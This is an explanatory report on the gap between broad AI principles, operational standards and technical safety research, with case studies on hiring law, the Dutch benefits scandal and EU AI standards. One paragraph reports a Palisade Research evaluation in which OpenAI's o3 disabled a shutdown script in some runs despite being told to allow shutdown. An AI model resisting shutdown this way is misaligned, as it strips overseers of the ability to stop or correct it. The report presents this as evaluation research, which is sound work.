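# The gap between AI principles, operational standards and technical safety research

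## What are the three layers and the gap between them?

AI governance is the body of laws, standards and working practices through which governments, companies and professional bodies try to keep artificial intelligence lawful, fair and safe. Writers often describe it as a stack of layers, and a common version has three. The top layer consists of principles, which are broad statements of what AI should be or do, such as "fair" or "under human oversight", with no test for whether a system meets them. The bottom layer is technical safety research, which measures, explains and changes the behaviour of AI systems to prevent harm. The middle layer consists of operational standards, which are written rules specific enough that one person can follow them and another can check whether they did. These range from international standards to a company's own procedures.

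The middle layer is the least developed of the three. *Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues, 2022) observed that there were many collections and reviews of ethical principles but few comprehensive frameworks for practice. Legislation has not solved this problem. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) points out that a law such as the European Union's AI Act may require a fairness assessment without specifying which methods, benchmarks or tools to use. Two assessors can therefore follow the rules and still reach opposite verdicts on the same system.

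### An example from each layer

The best-known principles come from the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles, the fourth of which concerns robustness, security and safety. A revision in May 2024 added that mechanisms should exist so that systems that risk causing undue harm or show undesired behaviour "can be overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed". To comply, an engineer would still need to know what counts as undue harm, who may trigger the override, how fast it must work and how often it may fail.

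American employment law provides an example of the middle layer that predates modern AI. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids hiring practices that produce unjustified disparities between groups, but its text does not define a disparity. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* describes how federal agencies issued guidelines in 1978 on how to compare pass rates, what threshold signals a problem and what kind of study shows that a test predicts job performance. The threshold, which became known as the four-fifths rule, is a ratio of 0.8. If 60 per cent of male applicants and 42 per cent of female applicants pass a test, the ratio is 0.7, so the agencies would generally treat the result as evidence of adverse impact. An employer can calculate this ratio before using the test, and an inspector can repeat the calculation afterwards. However, the agencies had paper-and-pencil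 tests in mind, and Just Security notes that neither Congress nor the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has written an equivalent for machine-learning hiring tools.

The bottom layer typically produces safety evaluations. In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research gave language models a series of simple mathematics problems, warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished, and counted how often a model disabled the shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 did so in 7 of 100 runs, even though it had been instructed to allow the shutdown. This result bears directly on the OECD's principle about overriding AI systems, but the principle sets no acceptable failure rate, so the experiment cannot settle whether o3 satisfied it. Someone would first have to decide which test counts, how many runs it needs and what share of failures is tolerable, which is the job of the middle layer.

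### What passes between the layers

Requirements become narrower and more detailed at each step from law to certification. Agarwal and Nene trace these steps for fairness: a law requires that AI systems be fair, a standard lists what a fair system must satisfy, a procedure sets out how to assess it, a tool carries out the measurement, and a certifier confirms the result. Mäntymäki and colleagues stress that principles and legal requirements do not ensure responsible use until organisations translate them into processes that staff can carry out.

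Methods and measurements also move in the opposite direction, from research to standards. Researchers had studied adversarial attacks, small changes to an input that make a model err, for about a decade before two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, published ISO/IEC 24029-2 in 2023. That standard gives a method for evaluating how well neural networks withstand such changes. Without the earlier research, a committee could have written little more than the principle that networks should be robust. The OECD text supports movement in both directions. It recommends that governments promote global technical standards and encourage internationally comparable indicators for measuring AI.

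Different people work at the two ends, which slows the exchange. Engineers who work on safety ask how a system fails and what counts as an effective test. Lawyers who work on regulation ask who is responsible for a failure and what process a person is owed before a decision affects them. Just Security argues that few people are fluent in both fields, and that the questions that have been hardest to specify in AI rules overlap with those that neither profession fully covers.

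### Kinds of rule in the middle layer

An operational standard can list the steps an organisation must take (a process standard) or set a result that a system must reach in a defined test (a performance standard). ISO/IEC 42001, the first international management-system standard for AI, is a process standard that covers how an organisation runs its AI work. Two companies could both follow it conscientiously and release systems with very different error rates. A performance standard would distinguish between their systems, but only as well as its test does, since a system can pass a test and still fail in conditions that the test left out.

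A performance standard needs both a test method, which specifies how a laboratory obtains a number, and a pass mark, which determines whether that number is good enough. The four-fifths rule had both, although a ratio below 0.8 did not by itself settle whether the employer's test was acceptable.

Rules also differ in who writes them. Recognised bodies such as ISO, IEC and the engineers' association IEEE publish formal standards, which outsiders can read and use to check a company's work. Some of these carry special legal weight, notably the harmonised standards that European bodies write at the European Commission's request. Companies write internal rules for themselves, such as a release checklist or a frontier safety framework, which sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when a model has them. A company can make its internal rules as strict as it likes,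 and can also rewrite them. Either kind of rule may contain a hard numerical limit or only a procedure.

### Where the layered pictures come from

The idea of governing AI in layers came from computer networking. In *A Layered Model for AI Governance*, Gasser and Almeida (2017) used the example of the Open Systems Interconnection model of the late 1970s, which divides communication between computers into separate levels. This division is meant to reduce the number of dependencies that anyone has to analyse at once. Their model has a social and legal layer at the top, an ethical layer below it, and a technical layer of algorithms and data at the bottom. Mäntymäki and colleagues summarise the model as placing standards in the technical layer, together with data governance and the accountability of algorithms.

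Gasser and Almeida also proposed that standards and principles for algorithms could come in the near term, and legislation later, once applications had matured. Europe legislated first. Legislators adopted the AI Act in 2024, and the standards bodies then missed an August 2025 deadline for the standards meant to spell out its requirements in technical terms.

Mäntymäki and colleagues drew the layers as an hourglass, a model they developed with companies and tried out at a large Finnish financial firm. The upper bulb is the environment: binding law, voluntary principles and pressure from customers or investors. The lower bulb is the AI system, with tasks that range from version control to health checks. The organisation is the neck, so everything that passes between the bulbs goes through it. Their middle layer is therefore an actor and its capabilities, whereas the three-layer picture has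 a set of documents there. The hourglass also has a different upward flow, which consists mostly of information that managers need about their own systems, plus the organisation's efforts to influence the outside world.

Agarwal and Nene describe five layers and assign responsibility for each. Governments and international organisations are responsible for the laws, standards organisations for the standards and the assessment procedures, researchers and industry for the measuring tools, and developers and auditors jointly for certification.

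| Model | Layers, from the top down | Place of standards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layered model (2017) | Social and legal; ethical; technical | Within the technical layer |
| Hourglass model (2022) | Environment; organisation; AI system | No separate layer |
| Five-layer framework (2025) | Laws and policies; standards; assessment procedures; tools and metrics; certification | Second layer, with test procedures in the third |

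The version with principles, operational standards and research simplifies all this. It helps locate the gap, but it puts law and voluntary principles on the same level, although a statute can carry fines and an OECD recommendation is not binding. It also suggests that every requirement passes through the middle layer, which some do not. Mäntymäki and colleagues draw a direct arrow from the environment to the AI system, because a law may itself prescribe, for instance, what documentation a system needs. Some documents also fit into more than one layer. Agarwal and Nene list India's fairness standard for AI under both standards and assessment procedures.

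A more serious omission is that writing operational standards requires value judgments, which the word "translation" obscures by making the work sound technical. To write a performance standard for a fraud detector, for example, someone has to decide how many honest people it may flag for each cheat it finds. Research can measure that ratio, but neither research nor a principle of fairness determines what ratio is acceptable.

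### The Dutch childcare benefits case

The Netherlands ran a fraud-control system without such a value. The Dutch state pays parents an advance on their childcare costs, up to 96 per cent for low-income households, and settles the exact amount later. From April 2013 to November 2019, the tax authority ran a "risk classification model" every month to select childcare and rent benefit applications for staff to check by hand.

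Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model worked. Its developers compared past applications that had turned out correct with others that had not, and arrived at several dozen risk factors, including whether the applicant held Dutch citizenship. An application's risk score was the weighted sum of the factors it met. The applications with the highest scores went to a civil servant, who received no explanation of the scores.

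An official's suspicion could ruin a family. A missing signature on a childcare contract was enough for the authority to reclaim everything the family had received, often tens of thousands of euros. Bouwmeester (2023), in *System failure in the digital welfare state*, gives an estimate that the authority wrongly treated 26,000 benefit recipients as deliberate frauds. The official count of victims is higher because it also covers other kinds of harm. The Ministerie van Financiën's progress report on compensation, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), put it at 43,753 of the 69,577 parents who had applied by the end of 2025. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

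Just Security treats the case as a failure of the middle layer. No published standard defined an acceptable error rate or adequate human review, so nothing outside the authority forced a correction while the harm accumulated. There is good evidence that the model itself was defective. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in July 2020 that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and a parliamentary inquiry found in 2024 that the model had no statistical correction for bias. The government's own follow-up study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), records both findings. In a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the government acknowledged that the model had disproportionately selected single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality.

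The official figures do not support blaming the algorithm for all 26,000 families, though. According to *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, the model selected 26,054 childcare applications between 2014 and 2019. The resemblance to the number of families is a coincidence, since those applications came from 20,022 people, of whom the government had at that point recognised 4,451 as victims. Even if all 20,022 had been victims, they would make up less than half of the parents in the latest count. (The data leave out 2013, the model's first year.)

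For the 2024 study, benefits staff reviewed samples of old files under the supervision of two outside professors. They found no sign that colleagues had treated applicants selected by the model more harshly than those selected by other checks. Among childcare applicants who had not fully answered a request for evidence, 71 of 221 in the model's group received a reminder, compared with 14 of 197 in the comparison group. The comparison group for rent benefits was unsuitable, so the finding is more reliable for childcare. It suggests that much of the harshness came from how the authority treated applicants generally, which a limit on the model's error rate would not have changed.

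Such a limit would also have been hard to write, because a standard would have had to define an error before it could cap the rate. After the manual check, officials left 30 per cent of the selected childcare benefits unchanged and raised another 7 per cent. There was no benchmark for judging whether 37 per cent was too many. It is also debatable whether an increase in the applicant's favour counts as a false alarm, since one stated aim of the model was to protect applicants from mistakes. The remaining 63 per cent is not a reliable measure of accuracy either. Officials stopped the benefit in 10,181 cases, and in 6,699 of these they had sent a letter asking for evidence but no reminder. Some of those parents may have been entitled to the full amount.

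The tax authority did have precise rules. If a parent whom officials had labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000, the authority recorded a finding of intent or gross negligence without checking, and the parent lost the right to repay in instalments. This rule was an operational standard, because staff could follow it and a supervisor could verify that they had. Amnesty International reports that the authority used the threshold only to speed up decisions on thousands of requests for payment plans.

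## Why does a principle not tell an engineer what to build?

Dutch tax officials who applied the €3,000 threshold knew exactly what to do, even when the result was unjust. Principles have the opposite weakness. An engineer who has to build a "fair" system can usually think of several designs that fit the word, each favouring different people. The principle gives no basis for choosing between them, even when all the facts are known.

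### A fair hiring tool

Suppose an employer wants a fair tool for screening job applicants. Group A has 200 applicants, 100 of them qualified, and group B has 100 applicants, 38 of them qualified. Suppose also, unrealistically, that the tool makes no mistakes. It accepts 50 per cent of group A and 38 per cent of group B. The ratio of these rates is 0.76, below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule, so the tool fails the rule even though it classified every applicant correctly.

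The engineer can raise the ratio to 0.8 by accepting two unqualified people from B, which brings that group's rate to 40 per cent. Rejecting five qualified people from A also works, because it lowers A's rate to 47.5 per cent, and 38 is four-fifths of 47.5. So does a mixture, such as accepting one more person from B and three fewer from A. Accepting the two people from B causes the fewest mistakes, but that is a sufficient reason to choose it only if all mistakes are equally bad. An airline hiring pilots might well prefer rejecting five qualified candidates to accepting two unqualified ones. The five would probably object, because they would lose a job on account of the group they belong to.

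Someone could also defend leaving the tool alone by arguing that it judges each applicant on merit. Someone else could reply that the gap between the groups reflects unequal schooling or past discrimination, which a fair employer should help to correct. All of these are ordinary uses of the word "fair".

In practice the engineer would not know who is qualified either. Developers train such tools on whatever records an employer has, such as managers' ratings of past staff. If those managers underrated people from group B, some of the 62 applicants the tool rejects could in fact do the job. The fairness principle does not help the engineer decide which records to trust.

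### Measures of fairness that exclude each other

Real tools make mistakes, so fairness can also be measured by comparing those mistakes across groups. A tool has equal error rates if qualified applicants are equally likely to be accepted whichever group they come from, and the same is true of unqualified applicants. It has equal reliability if the people it accepts are equally likely to be qualified whichever group they come from. Without equal reliability, managers would have a reason to trust the tool's choices less for one group. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that a tool generally cannot satisfy both measures when the groups contain different shares of qualified people.

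The proof takes only a few lines. Let p be the share of a group's applicants who are qualified, t the share of the qualified whom the tool accepts, and f the share of the unqualified whom it accepts. Accepted people who are qualified then make up p × t of the group, and accepted people who are not make up (1 − p) × f. Let v be the share of accepted people who are qualified. It equals p × t divided by the sum of those two quantities, and rearranging gives:

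f = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − v) / v) × t

If two groups have the same t and v but different p, they must have different f, unless the tool never accepts an unqualified person. In that case, v is 1 and f is zero in both groups.

The table applies this to the hiring example, with ten times as many applicants to avoid fractions of people. Both imperfect tools accept 80 per cent of the qualified applicants in each group.

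| Tool | Accepted from A (of 2,000) | Accepted from B (of 1,000) | Ratio of acceptance rates | Unqualified applicants accepted (A; B) | Accepted applicants who are qualified (A; B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 1,000 | 380 | 0.76 | 0%; 0% | 100%; 100% |
| Equal error rates | 900 | 366 | 0.81 | 10%; 10% | 88.9%; 83.1% |
| Equal reliability | 900 | 342 | 0.76 | 10%; 6.1% | 88.9%; 88.9% |

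The tool with equal error rates misjudges 438 of the 3,000 applicants but passes the four-fifths rule, while the perfect tool fails it. The errors bring the two groups' acceptance rates closer together. A lottery would score even better, with a ratio of acceptance rates close to 1, because the ratio only compares how often each group is accepted and doesn't measure whether the tool picks capable people.

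Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a score. Their first condition is that a score should mean the same thing in every group. For example, 70 per cent of the people who score 70 per cent should be qualified, whichever group they belong to. The second is that the average score of qualified people should be the same in every group, and the third is that the average score of unqualified people should be too. A tool can meet all three conditions only if the groups contain equal shares of qualified people or the tool predicts perfectly. It can come close to meeting them only if one of those exceptions nearly holds. Better engineering can therefore reduce this conflict, but the perfect tool in the table would still fail the four-fifths rule.

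An engineer can respond by choosing one fairness measure and explaining the choice. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) calls such efforts laudable but insufficient, and gives the example of a tool that advises judges on sentencing. Developers may have trained and tested it on data from one region, and it may work badly in another. A judge may trust it too much or too little, or may care about second chances while the tool is designed for predictive accuracy. A fairness measure calculated in the laboratory may therefore not hold for the sentences judges pass.

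### What the four-fifths rule settles

American regulators handled the ambiguity by treating a low ratio as the start of an inquiry. According to the EEOC (2024), the commission that enforces Title VII, a ratio below 0.8 may be excusable if the gap is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. A ratio above 0.8 may still count as adverse impact if the gap is both statistically and practically significant.

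The original example, with 300 applicants, is borderline. If both groups had the same underlying chance of acceptance, the probability of a gap at least this large would be 4.9 per cent by a standard test for comparing two proportions, just under the customary limit of 5 per cent. With a common correction for small counts, it would be 6.5 per cent. The guidelines' passage on adverse impact does not specify a test or a limit, so two competent inspectors could disagree about the perfect tool.

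An employer may keep a tool that has an adverse impact after validating it, which means showing in a study that it predicts or measures job performance. The perfect tool would pass easily. The employer must also look for alternatives that are about equally valid and have less impact. Evidence that justifies using a tool to pass or fail applicants may not justify using it to rank them. The guidelines therefore never required anyone to accept the two people from B or reject the five from A. They set out a procedure for justifying the tool instead of deciding which outcome is fair.

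Adjusting the results by group would also be legally risky. The 1991 amendments to Title VII forbid employers to alter the results of employment tests on the basis of race or sex. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had outperformed others. The Court found that the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for believing that keeping the results would make it liable. An engineer who adjusts a tool's results by group to reach 0.8 could therefore violate Title VII while trying to comply with it.

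That dilemma is central to the US government's current case against the guidelines. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (9 June 2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional. It argues that they push employers to take race into account by making them liable for unequal outcomes regardless of intent. It also objects to the burden of validation. Depending on the type of study, an employer must document between 19 and 34 items that the guidelines class as essential. The hiring example gives this objection some force, since changing the decision on two applicants costs far less than a validation study.

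The Justice Department's alternative is much weaker. It would presume that selection procedures are related to the job, and would hold employers liable only for irrational or arbitrary ones. A tool that predicts performance poorly could pass. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the stricter reading in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She argues that any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. Both sides claim to be applying the same ban on discrimination, but an engineer would need to do far more testing to satisfy Burrows than to satisfy the Justice Department.

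The Office of Legal Counsel acknowledged in June 2026 that the guidelines were still in effect. Federal agencies have since been withdrawing them one at a time. The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026) removed the copy for federal contractors, effective 26 October, but did not affect other agencies' use of the guidelines. The EEOC planned to issue its own final rescission in November, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). By late October it had sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

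Rescinding the guidelines would leave Title VII in place. As the National Law Review points out, rejected applicants and state agencies could still challenge a tool with a disparate impact, and the employer could still defend it as job-related and necessary for the business. But the employer would lose the officially accepted method of proving that defence. Courts might keep using the guidelines' validation principles because they draw on decades of research and case law.

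### When two principles conflict

*The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019) focuses more on conflicts between principles than on the meaning of any single word. A health service might improve its diagnoses by collecting more patient data, but patients would lose some privacy. A list that contains both "beneficial" and "respects privacy" doesn't indicate how much of one to give up for the other. Whittlestone and colleagues recommend that the field study such tensions directly and work out how to resolve them in particular cases.

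Broad wording can also postpone a necessary argument. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in 2022, defined harm and "high-impact" systems in general terms and left the details to later regulations. The bill died in 2025 after criticism from industry, unions, civil society and academics. According to Just Security, much of the opposition was to this structure, because critics could not judge rules that nobody had written yet.

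Two requirements in Europe's AI Act can conflict. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively, and Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Just Security notes that the Act leaves open what a provider should do when people cannot effectively oversee the system that performs best under Article 15. The word "appropriate" softens the conflict, since a provider need not build the most accurate system possible, but it does not specify how much accuracy a provider may give up for better oversight.

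Suppose a benefits agency can choose between a simple scoring system that is wrong on 800 of 10,000 claims and a complex one that is wrong on 500. Caseworkers can follow the simple system's reasoning and catch half of its errors, which leaves 400. They catch only a tenth of the complex system's errors, which leaves 450, so the simple system is better overall. If they caught only a quarter of the simple system's errors, 600 would remain and the complex system would be better. The agency could therefore resolve part of the conflict by testing each system with the staff who will use it. A standard could require that test, but it would still have to settle whether a claimant is owed a decision that an official can explain, even if this means more errors in total.

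### The comparison with medicine

Doctors also work with broad principles. The four well-known principles of medical ethics are respect for the patient's autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice, and lists of AI principles closely resemble them. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argues that AI developers cannot use their principles the way doctors do, because AI development lacks four supports that medicine has: common aims, a professional history, proven methods for putting principles into practice, and strong accountability.

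Mittelstadt argues that doctors and patients have a common aim, since both want the patient to get better, and that doctors have a duty to put the patient's interests first. Developers mostly work for companies whose interests can differ from those of the people their systems affect. The contrast is less sharp than it seems, since hospitals and drug companies also need revenue. Schiff and colleagues similarly warn against treating a technology company as a single actor with a purely commercial motive. But the point about duty is still sound, and the hiring example strengthens it. A conscientious developer would have to choose whether to put the employer, the applicants from A or the applicants from B first.

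The claim about professional history is true of AI development in general but not of every use of AI. Medicine has had centuries to build up norms of good practice, while AI developers come from many disciplines and need no licence. But some of the fields they work in do have such norms. The 1978 guidelines were meant to be consistent with the 1974 edition of standards for psychological tests that three professional associations had prepared. The regulators could specify what a validation study should contain because psychologists had already worked much of it out. A developer of hiring tools can draw on that work, but a developer of general-purpose chatbots has no equivalent body of practice.

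Medicine applies its principles through methods such as ethics committees, review boards and clinical guidelines. Mittelstadt observes that in AI one can rarely deduce a requirement from a principle without considering the technology, its use and local norms. AI developers do have methods, but few are "proven", to use Mittelstadt's word. Schiff and colleagues cite a 2019 review that identified 106 tools and methods for responsible AI. They complain that there are too many to sort through, that few come with practical guidance, and that hardly anyone has tested which of them work and where.

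The part of the argument about accountability is now the most dated. A doctor can face a malpractice suit or lose the right to practise. In 2019 there was little comparable law specific to AI, but Europe has since adopted the AI Act, under which companies can be fined for violations. Individual developers still have no licence to lose, and responsibility can become unclear when it is divided among engineers, managers and legal staff, which Schiff and colleagues call the "many hands" problem. Penalties also do little to guide an engineer until someone specifies what compliance involves.

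Mittelstadt's comparison explains why principles are not enough, but it does not show that they are useless. A common reply is that they are a necessary starting point, since nobody can write a standard for fairness before deciding that fairness matters. *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (Seger, 2022) finds this reply vulnerable to the same complaint, that principles are hard to turn into rules. Seger thinks principles are valuable mainly because they influence the culture in which developers work. Experiments on whether codes of ethics change people's decisions can help test this claim about behaviour.

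The history of Title VII supports the reply that a principle is a starting point, but it also shows how much work remains after that. Congress banned employment discrimination in 1964. In 1971 the Supreme Court applied the ban to a power company that required a high school diploma and an intelligence test, neither of which was significantly related to success in the job. Four federal agencies agreed on the guidelines in 1978, fourteen years after the statute. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, has removed those guidelines from its hiring rules but kept the requirement that selection methods be job-related, so federal hiring managers now have less guidance on how to prove that they meet the requirement.

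## What do today's AI standards require, and what do they leave open?

The main AI standards published since 2023 set out how an organisation should look for risks, assign responsibility, test its systems and keep records, but they leave the organisation to decide what result is good enough. The 1978 hiring guidelines gave American employers a ratio to calculate and a threshold to compare it with, but the AI standards rarely offer either.

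### Voluntary frameworks from NIST and ISO

The best-known American document is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, released in January 2023. Congress ordered it in a 2020 statute, but nobody has to use it. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) groups 72 recommended outcomes under four functions. "Govern" covers policies and accountability across the organisation. "Map" means establishing what a system is for and whom it could harm, "measure" means testing for those harms, and "manage" means deciding what to do about them, including whether to release the system.

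One of these outcomes, on safety, is that the organisation shows that the system's remaining risk does not exceed the organisation's risk tolerance. Another is that the organisation determines and documents that tolerance. NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", and defines the term as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. A bank could decide that its loan-screening model may wrongly reject 2 per cent of creditworthy applicants, while a competitor settles on 10 per cent. Both could fully follow the framework, even though the rejected applicants bear much of the risk that the banks have accepted. NIST does advise organisations to stop developing or using a system when severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present, but it doesn't say how likely a catastrophe has to be.

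The framework is under revision. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the agency's overview page on AI, still listed the framework under its old name after an update on 30 September 2026. NIST is also adding "profiles" that apply the framework to particular uses. It published one for generative AI in July 2024, and in April 2026 its *AI Risk Management Framework* page announced a concept note for another, on critical infrastructure. Profiles are more specific than the framework, but the planned one will offer operators practices "to consider" rather than a standard they must meet.

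ISO/IEC 42001, the international management-system standard, is stricter in that an outside auditor can certify an organisation against it. Top managers must adopt an AI policy. The organisation must then assess the risks of its systems and their possible effects on people, choose measures to control those risks, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where training data came from, and the organisation must justify any it leaves out. The standard also requires the organisation to set criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, but does not supply them.

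ISO/IEC 23894 gives more detailed advice on risk management, but only as recommendations, so auditors do not certify against it. It adapts ISO 31000, a general standard that defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which in practice are usually the organisation's own. A benefits agency that considered only its budget and reputation could rate wrongful fraud accusations as a minor risk if few of the accused families were likely to sue. ISO/IEC 42001 partly guards against this by requiring an assessment of effects on individuals and society.

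The European Commission concluded that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires, and asked for a new standard. European standards bodies may adopt international standards in full, and prefer to build on them, so the decision to start again was deliberate.

### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the AI Act states what a provider must achieve but leaves the technical method open. European product law calls such provisions essential requirements. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the technical detail, and the Commission has requested them on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

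A harmonised standard begins with this request, which specifies the legal requirements the European standards bodies are to cover. For AI, a joint committee of two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for the work. Experts from industry, academia and civil society write the text, and Commission officials observe the meetings but do not draft. National standards bodies then comment and vote. Once the standard is published, the Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the Act and, if so, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

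The citation gives the standard its legal force. A provider that follows a cited standard has a presumption of conformity, so authorities must treat it as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. If a regulator doubts that a hiring tool keeps adequate logs, the provider can show that it followed the relevant clauses, and the regulator must then prove that the logs are inadequate. Without a cited standard, the provider would have to argue that its own logging method satisfies the Act. The presumption covers only the articles of the Act that are mapped to the standard's clauses in an annex, so a provider cannot use a logging standard to defend its system's accuracy.

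Harmonised standards are voluntary, as the quality management standard, EN 18286:2026, makes explicit. CEN members finished voting on it in June 2026. Its October 2025 draft, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), requires a provider to put managers in charge of compliance, control changes to its systems, supervise suppliers, monitor systems after release and report serious incidents. "Quality" in this standard means compliance with the AI Act, whereas in ordinary quality management it includes satisfying customers. The provider must set measurable quality objectives but chooses them itself.

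The provider also chooses how to prove that a system meets the essential requirements. Clause 4.4.3.1 of the draft allows cited harmonised standards, specifications the Commission has adopted, other standards, or the provider's own technical solution. In one of the draft's examples, a company that makes AI-enabled fall detectors relies on a solution it developed internally after an in-depth risk assessment. EN 18286 does not specify how many falls the detector may miss. An engineer who wants that number would naturally look next in the standard on risk management.

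### Following one clause to the point of decision

That standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is still a draft, known as prEN 18228, and went out for comment in May 2026. It sets out a cycle like the one used in product safety. The provider identifies hazards, estimates the probability and severity of the resulting harm, compares each risk with a criterion, reduces the risks that are too high, and evaluates what remains. VDE's *Risk Management for High-risk AI Systems* (2026), from a German engineering association that also sells advice on the subject, describes the order in which a provider must try to reduce risk: safer design, then protective measures, and only then warnings and training for users. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the provider may not put the system on the market.

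Much therefore depends on what counts as "acceptable". The draft's scope clause says that it requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptability "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". Clause 4.2.2 makes management responsible for a policy for establishing these criteria. Clause 4.4 sets out one process for establishing and updating criteria for individual risks, and another for all the remaining risks taken together. *AI Risk Management* defines an acceptable risk as one accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society". The introduction leaves the provider to evaluate whether the remaining risks are acceptable, taking into account the state of the art.

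The draft gives no further instruction here, so the provider has to decide. In theory, the reference to society's values rules out a purely selfish criterion, but a company cannot look those values up. A note describes consultation as useful when providers define their criteria. Two annexes cover criteria for fundamental rights and the evidence behind criteria, but both are informative, so they are not binding. The state of the art is of limited help too. The draft defines it as what is currently and generally accepted as good practice, which need not include the latest research. The benchmark will be weak if an industry's common practice is lax or doesn't exist.

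The two imperfect hiring tools from the earlier example show how much this leaves open. With the equal-error-rates tool, the share of accepted applicants who were qualified differed between the groups by 5.8 percentage points. With the equal-reliability tool, the share of unqualified applicants who were accepted differed by 3.9 points.

Suppose one provider sets a written limit of two percentage points on how much the share of unqualified applicants who are accepted may differ between groups. A second provider applies the same limit to the share of accepted applicants who are qualified. Both criteria are objective in the sense that anyone with the data can repeat the calculation. But the first provider would release the tool with equal error rates and withhold the other, while the second would do the reverse. A third could set its limit at ten points and release either tool.

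If the Commission cited the standard in its present form, a provider that followed the process could claim the presumption of conformity for a criterion it had chosen itself. A regulator who thought ten points far too generous would have to show why, and could not point to a number in the standard. The Commission could still refuse to cite the text, and CEN-CENELEC can still change it.

The committee had good reasons for not adding a number. For a machine with moving parts, the number might be injuries per million hours of use. But the AI Act also protects fundamental rights, and the draft counts any interference with a right as harm, even if the person suffers no material loss. Reading someone's private records without consent is one example. There is no agreed unit for measuring such harms, and the draft's definition of severity includes a note that it does not imply a numerical measure.

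### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The European standards now in preparation cover high-risk systems, not the general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. The nearest thing to a standard for these models is the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which independent experts drafted and the Commission endorsed. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) describes it as the world's first major effort to translate high-level principles of AI safety into something more concrete. The Code's baseline requirements apply to every signatory, but its safety and security chapter applies only to those whose models carry "systemic risk". In practice, these are the most capable models, whose misuse or failure could cause harm on a very large scale.

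A signatory with such a model must assess the model's risks throughout its life, protect it from theft and send the EU's AI Office a report on it before release. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the report covers how the company identified and reduced the risks and what external evaluators found. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories recognise that they will often have to adopt at least the state of the art, unless they can conclusively rule out a systemic risk by less advanced means. But the company again defines what level of risk is acceptable. It divides each systemic risk into tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and explains which tiers it will accept.

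The Code is more specific about people. Commitment 8 concerns who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk, and Measure 8.1 divides that responsibility into four parts. Take a company whose new model might help criminals to attack computer networks:

- Risk ownership means managing the danger day to day, including the response if something goes wrong. It would typically fall to the executives who run research or product development.
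- Support and monitoring means helping those executives and checking on them, perhaps as chief risk officer.
- Oversight means supervising the whole arrangement, for example through a committee of the board.
- Assurance means telling the board whether the arrangement works, which is a job for internal or external auditors.

The company must describe this division in its safety and security framework. The measure also includes an example arrangement, and a signatory that adopts it counts as fulfilling the measure. Under that arrangement, the executive who monitors the risk may not also run the research or product work that creates it. An outsider with an organisation chart could check this in a few minutes, which makes it a better operational standard than most requirements in the formal standards.

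The rest of Commitment 8 is looser. Measure 8.2 requires the company to give the responsible people appropriate staff, money, information and computing power, but "appropriate" does not settle which team gets computing power when two need it. For example, a safety team might need a thousand processors for a month to test a model properly, and the product team might want the same processors. Measure 8.3 requires the company to promote a healthy risk culture.

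In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret the three measures. It concentrates on Measure 8.1 on the grounds that 8.1 most needs clarification, which is a little surprising because it is the most concrete of the three. The report interprets the wording in light of related law and the measure's purpose, and compares the result with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It then recommends priorities for implementing each measure and provides a detailed checklist for 8.1 only.

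An article of the AI Act thus leads to a commitment, then to a measure, and finally to a checklist for employees. Signatories have committed themselves to the Code but not to the checklist, so a company could divide the roles differently and defend its choice. Following every item would only establish who decides whether to release a dangerous model, and those people would still have to decide how much danger to accept.

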